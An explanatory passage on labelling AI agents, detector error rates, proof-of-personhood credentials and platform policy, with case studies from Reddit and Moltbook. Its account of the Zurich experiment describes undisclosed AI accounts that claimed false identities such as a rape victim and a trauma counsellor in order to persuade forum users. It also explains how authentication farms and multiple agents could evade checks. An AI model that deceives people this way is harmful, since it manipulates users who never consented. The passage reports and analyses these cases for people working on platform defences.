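For the 154 of 299 who misunderstood Twitter's checkmark, this is

1.96 × √(0.515 × 0.485/299) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true figure for American adults was therefore probably between 46% and 57%, assuming that the sample represented them. More than half of the respondents were wrong, but the survey can't establish that more than half of the country was.

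Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin of error. A platform that wants to be within 3 points needs about 1,070 people, which is rarely worth the money for a first test. Testing 300 people is enough to show the problem if half of them misunderstand the badge.

Detecting a small difference between two badge designs takes a large sample. If 52% of 300 people misread the old badge and 46% of another 300 misread the new one, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the 6-point improvement could be chance. With the same sample sizes, a fall from 52% to 30% would be convincing evidence that people misread the new badge less often.

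The platform should decide before the test how much misunderstanding it will accept. Suppose it sets a limit of 10% for people who think a human wrote the agent's messages. If 30 of 300 participants make that mistake, the badge does not pass, because the true rate could be nearly 14%. It would pass with 15 mistakes, since the true rate would then probably be no more than about 8%.

These margins account only for chance variation. People who answer online surveys for money may be more used to technology than the seller, so the platform should also recruit from its own customers, including older ones and those who use a screen reader. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the wording or the check behind it.

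## Dealing with accounts that carry no mark

Most accounts carry no badge or label. A person can infer little from a missing mark, just as a website can infer little from a missing signature. Honest operators accept marks that dishonest ones avoid, so labelling more agents does little to expose those with dishonest operators.

A missing mark is informative only if nearly all the honest accounts that could carry the mark do. Suppose 1,000 buyers write to sellers in a week, 100 of them are swindlers, and only honest buyers can get a mark. If 10% of the honest buyers get it, 810 honest buyers and 100 swindlers remain unmarked. About 11% of unmarked buyers are then swindlers, barely more than the 10% among all buyers. If 90% of the honest buyers get it, 90 honest buyers and 100 swindlers remain unmarked, and a seller has good reason to be careful with any unmarked buyer.

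An "AI agent" label can help people judge unlabeled accounts only if almost every agent carries it, because an agent without the label looks like a person. A mark showing that a human is behind an account could also help people judge accounts without it, if most people had one and scammers couldn't get many.

### The University of Zurich's hidden accounts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

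The team's anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In all three conditions, the software drafted 16 replies and chose one, which a researcher reviewed for harmful content.

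The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The human figure includes people who wrote only a quick sentence, but the personalised replies' rate was also higher than that of about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. The gap between 17% and 18% is too small to show that profiling people helped. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they answered because those posts were no longer on the forum, and the people who wrote them might have responded differently.

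A delta comes from someone who has asked for counter-arguments, so the rates probably don't apply in other settings. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36. The participants in the eight-week group knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its aim, so the study tested hiding a chatbot's aim rather than hiding that it is an AI.

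The Zurich team reported that no user raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. Many of the comments gave readers false reasons to trust them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience of trauma. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

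The main objection was that nobody had consented. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

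Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers said disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university at first defended the project's value and called its risks minimal. Disclosing each comment would have defeated a test of hidden accounts, but this doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators, who had helped other researchers. Some related questions can be studied without concealment. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when it was openly disclosed as AI.

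Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, honest users with unmarked accounts will be distrusted too.

### What a detector's mistakes mean for bans

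Since readers didn't notice the Zurich accounts, a platform might rely on software to find similar accounts. The hypothetical detector from the discussion of inferred labels catches 90% of undeclared agents and wrongly flags 1% of humans. The table gives its full results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agents | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Humans | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
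| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged accounts that belong to humans is

9,800 / 27,800 ≈ 35%.

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of humans, but 35% of the accounts it flags are human because there are 49 humans for every undeclared agent. If 20% of accounts were undeclared agents, the same detector would flag 180,000 agents and 8,000 humans, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be human. A platform therefore needs an estimate of how common undeclared agents are, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures, to predict how many people it will wrongly accuse.

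A flag from this detector is a good reason to look at an account more closely, since 65% of flagged accounts are agents, compared with 2% of all accounts. But the other 35% are human, so a flag is a poor reason for a ban. To keep humans below 5% of flagged accounts while catching 90% of agents, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human in a thousand. The platform could also require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If the detector then caught 60% of agents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of humans, it would flag 12,000 agents and 980 humans. About 8% of flagged accounts would be human, but 8,000 agents would go unflagged.

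Reviewing appeals takes a lot of time at this scale. If every flagged account appeals and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take 4,633 hours, or about a month's work for 29 full-time reviewers. Reviewers can't rely on how human an appeal sounds, because an agent can write a moving one. PPC Land (2026) reports that a Reddit user described losing an Instagram account to a mistaken automation flag. She had sent video recordings of herself, but this didn't restore the account, and she found no way to appeal to a person.

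A quick check that a human is present can reduce the number of appeals. Suppose the platform asks all 27,800 flagged accounts to complete one, and 95% of the people and the owners of half the agents do so. These rates are also invented. The platform would then restrict 490 people and 9,000 agents, so about 5% of the restricted accounts would be human. The other 9,000 agents would keep operating because their owners had passed the check. The restriction should be temporary and limited, such as a pause on contacting strangers, until someone has heard the appeal.

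### Proof of personhood, step by step

A stronger option is proof of personhood, which is evidence that a human is behind an account and need not reveal who. Much of the current discussion starts from *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which builds on research into anonymous credentials going back to the 1980s. Its design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to use the credential to link that person's activity across services.

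For the bicycle buyer, it could work like this:

1. She enrols with an issuer by showing that she is a person who hasn't had a credential from it before. Her evidence could be a passport, a tax number or a scan of her eyes. Some part of the process must have happened in the physical world, where software can't stand in for her.
2. The issuer signs a credential, which her phone stores with a secret number. The issuer keeps only what it needs to refuse a second application.
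3. When she joins the marketplace, her phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the marketplace that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
5. The marketplace checks whether it has seen the pseudonym before. If it has, it can refuse a second account or enforce an earlier ban.
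6. The credential expires after a while, and she has to show again that she is its rightful holder.

Adler and colleagues leave the choice of cryptography open. One common way to carry out the third step is

pseudonym = *H*(secret, `bikes.example`),

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but, in practice, impossible to reverse. The same secret always gives the same result at the marketplace and a different one at her pharmacy. The two can't match her pseudonyms even if they pool their records with the issuer.

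Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, so someone who enrols with four issuers could open four accounts at a marketplace that accepts them all. Adler and colleagues prefer having several issuers because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power. Even so, a swindler would need at least 250 people to open 1,000 accounts there.

In 2024, AI systems couldn't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. The second is less safe to assume now, so an issuer should be able to replace its cryptographic algorithms quickly.

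The best-known working system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. People enrol mainly through the Orb, a device that scans the iris to check that they haven't enrolled already. Adler and colleagues also mention BrightID, Proof of Humanity and a Person Credential from the Province of British Columbia, but they don't assess whether existing systems meet their two requirements. They note that some systems are tied to a cryptocurrency, which gives the issuer and its users financial interests unrelated to proving who is human.

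### What Reddit's human checks establish

Reddit began talking about human checks soon after the Zurich experiment became public, according to Social Media Today. In March 2026, it announced these checks for accounts that show signs of automation, along with its [App] label. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the checks would be rare, and accounts that fail may be restricted. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that the checks would use passkeys and Face ID for now, and that Reddit was still considering World ID. Reddit wants to use government ID only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

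A passkey is a key pair like those that agents use to sign web requests, but the device uses the secret key only after someone unlocks it, typically with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. With Face ID, the phone compares the face in front of it with one it has stored, and Reddit receives a signature but no face data.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone unlocked a device that holds the account's key | How many accounts that person has; who writes the posts |
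| Face scan on the phone | Someone whose face the phone recognises was there | How many accounts that person has; who writes the posts |
| Personhood credential | Someone used a credential that the issuer gave to one person | Whether that person still controls it; who writes the posts |
| Government ID | The person at the check matched a document | Who uses the account afterwards |

None of these checks shows that a human writes the posts, and Huffman doesn't claim that they do. In Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he describes the question as whether there is "actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools that person is using. This fits Reddit's decision to let people write with AI. But such a check wouldn't have helped the users of r/ChangeMyView. A researcher reviewed every comment from the 33 accounts there, so someone was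 available to touch a phone for each account, and all of them could have passed. A personhood credential would have helped more, because the team would have had to find more people or run fewer accounts.

Many users welcomed the labels but resisted any verification, according to PPC Land, and several said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory. Many also feared that the detector would flag real people, who would then have to hand over biometrics or an ID to get back in. Reddit also plans to use other users' reports and comments as evidence of automation, so a hostile group could report someone with an unpopular opinion until Reddit demands a check. Huffman's announcement gave no specific safeguard against this. A mistaken restriction may soon do more harm, because Reddit plans to make everyone log in even to read, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit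 Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

### Borrowed credentials and human-vouched agents

People can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to software. They expect such farms to appear wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts, so each service needs its own limit on accounts per person.

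Even with such a limit, a swindler who steals more than he paid for a credential profits, as he would with an identity tied to a device. But once the marketplace bans that pseudonym, he has to recruit another person for the next theft. The person who sold the credential is banned too, and may not have understood that this could happen. Expiry helps because the swindler needs the original holder to renew the credential.

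Delegation is harder to classify. The bicycle buyer might prove that she is human, open an account and then let her agent write every message. On a marketplace that allows agents, this is fine as long as the label changes. A dating service might forbid it, but Adler and colleagues concede that the service would struggle to notice a handover after sign-up. It would have to look for signs of automation again, which is error-prone.

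They also propose using the credential openly for agents. A verified person vouches for her agent, and the marketplace learns that a real person is behind it without learning who. If the agent cheats and she does nothing, the marketplace suspends her right to vouch for agents. With a limit of, say, three agents per person, anyone who wanted 10,000 agents would need at least 3,334 people to vouch for them.

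A buyer could easily trick the bicycle seller by sending several agents, each posing as a different customer, to offer €120, €125 and €130, so that a later offer of €170 seems generous. If all the agents depend on the same credential, the marketplace can see that they have one principal and warn the seller or block the offers.

Vouching for an agent doesn't show how much it may spend, and it doesn't give a seller the name needed to sue, because the credential is designed to hide that name. Vouching also doesn't suit a shop's agent, which acts for a company. An employee who vouched for the agent with her own credential could lose her personal access if the shop misbehaved, so companies need credentials of their own.

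### Humans posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026 and had the opposite problem. Its accounts discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence of what agents do when left alone.

Moltbook's agent mark was weak evidence that an AI had written a post. Anyone with the right key could post as an agent, and Moltbook could check the key but not whether a model or a person had written the text. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each.

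Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents acting autonomously from those influenced by humans. The software behind most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can intervene at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

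Timing is only indirect evidence of whether an agent acts independently. An unreliable computer can also cause irregular posting, as Li acknowledges, and a person who prompts an agent at midnight hasn't necessarily written its post. Regular posting doesn't establish independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human-written files set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that posts on schedule may still be repeating beliefs its owner gave it.

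A credential would have difficulty keeping people from posting as agents on Moltbook, because a person can always paste text into an agent's account. A limit on agents per verified human would at least have prevented inflated registration numbers. With a limit of three each, 17,000 people could have registered at most 51,000 agents, rather than 1.5 million.

### Exclusion, biometrics and anonymity

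Adler and colleagues say that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential. They reply that issuers can accept other kinds of evidence and that services can make the credential optional. Some people now shut out of online services because they lack a digital identity might even gain access.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because an optional credential still affects people who don't have one. Adler and colleagues expect that people will come to distrust agents without a human's backing, since any agent with a trustworthy principal has a reason to show it. They also worry that people who choose not to verify themselves will have their opinions discounted. This is the same effect, which is welcome when it applies to unbacked agents but harms these people. Suppose 30% of the 900 honest buyers in the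 earlier example can't enrol and the rest do. A seller who ignores unmarked buyers would then turn away 270 honest people to avoid 100 swindlers.

The objection to biometrics is that people can't change their irises after a leak. Governments have restricted Worldcoin, the former name of World ID's parent project, because they said its data collection broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues point out that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics, but issuers that rely on documents exclude people without papers, whom an iris scan can enrol. Offering a choice of issuers handles this better than any single method, but it lets each person hold several credentials.

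A credential's mathematics alone can't guarantee anonymity, since services can still link people through their browsers, addresses or payment cards. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest service could trick people into uploading their passports by pretending that the credential needs renewing. Some people will also stay silent because they don't believe the assurances of anonymity. A forum for political argument should therefore let people post without a credential. The bicycle buyer loses less anonymity by showing one, since the marketplace already has her address.

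A personhood credential also makes wrongful bans last longer. Today, a wrongly banned user can usually open another account. If the ban applies to her pseudonym, she can't, and the 9,800 people whom the detector flagged could return only by appealing. Platforms should not tie a ban to a person's credential on a detector's evidence alone.

### Limiting risky actions, whoever performs them

A platform can often avoid having to determine who is human by limiting what any account may do. The marketplace might let a new account contact ten sellers a day, hold each payment until someone has collected the goods, and delay withdrawals after a change of bank details. The spending limits and confirmations for agents already work this way. Users don't need to have their eyes scanned, and a mistake delays an honest person rather than making her lose her account.

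These limits inconvenience people who do a lot of honest business, such as a dealer who writes to forty sellers every morning. They also apply per account, so a swindler can get around them by opening many accounts, as an operator could by running many copies of an agent. The marketplace could solve both problems by asking for a personhood credential, or a company's credential, only when someone wants to go beyond the basic limit. The dealer would have a reason to show a credential, and the bicycle buyer could still send her ten messages without one.

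Limits work best when the harm comes from payments or volume. They would not have stopped the Zurich accounts, which each posted about 46 comments in four months, or one every two or three days. The harm came from false claims of personal experience, which can do as much damage from an account that posts rarely as from one that posts often. A forum can tell readers that it hasn't checked users' claims about their own lives, and moderators can ask for evidence when an argument depends on such a claim.

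The bicycle seller is in a better position, because she doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent is writing to her. Keeping the bicycle until the marketplace confirms that it holds her €240 protects her from a human swindler as well as from an unmarked agent.
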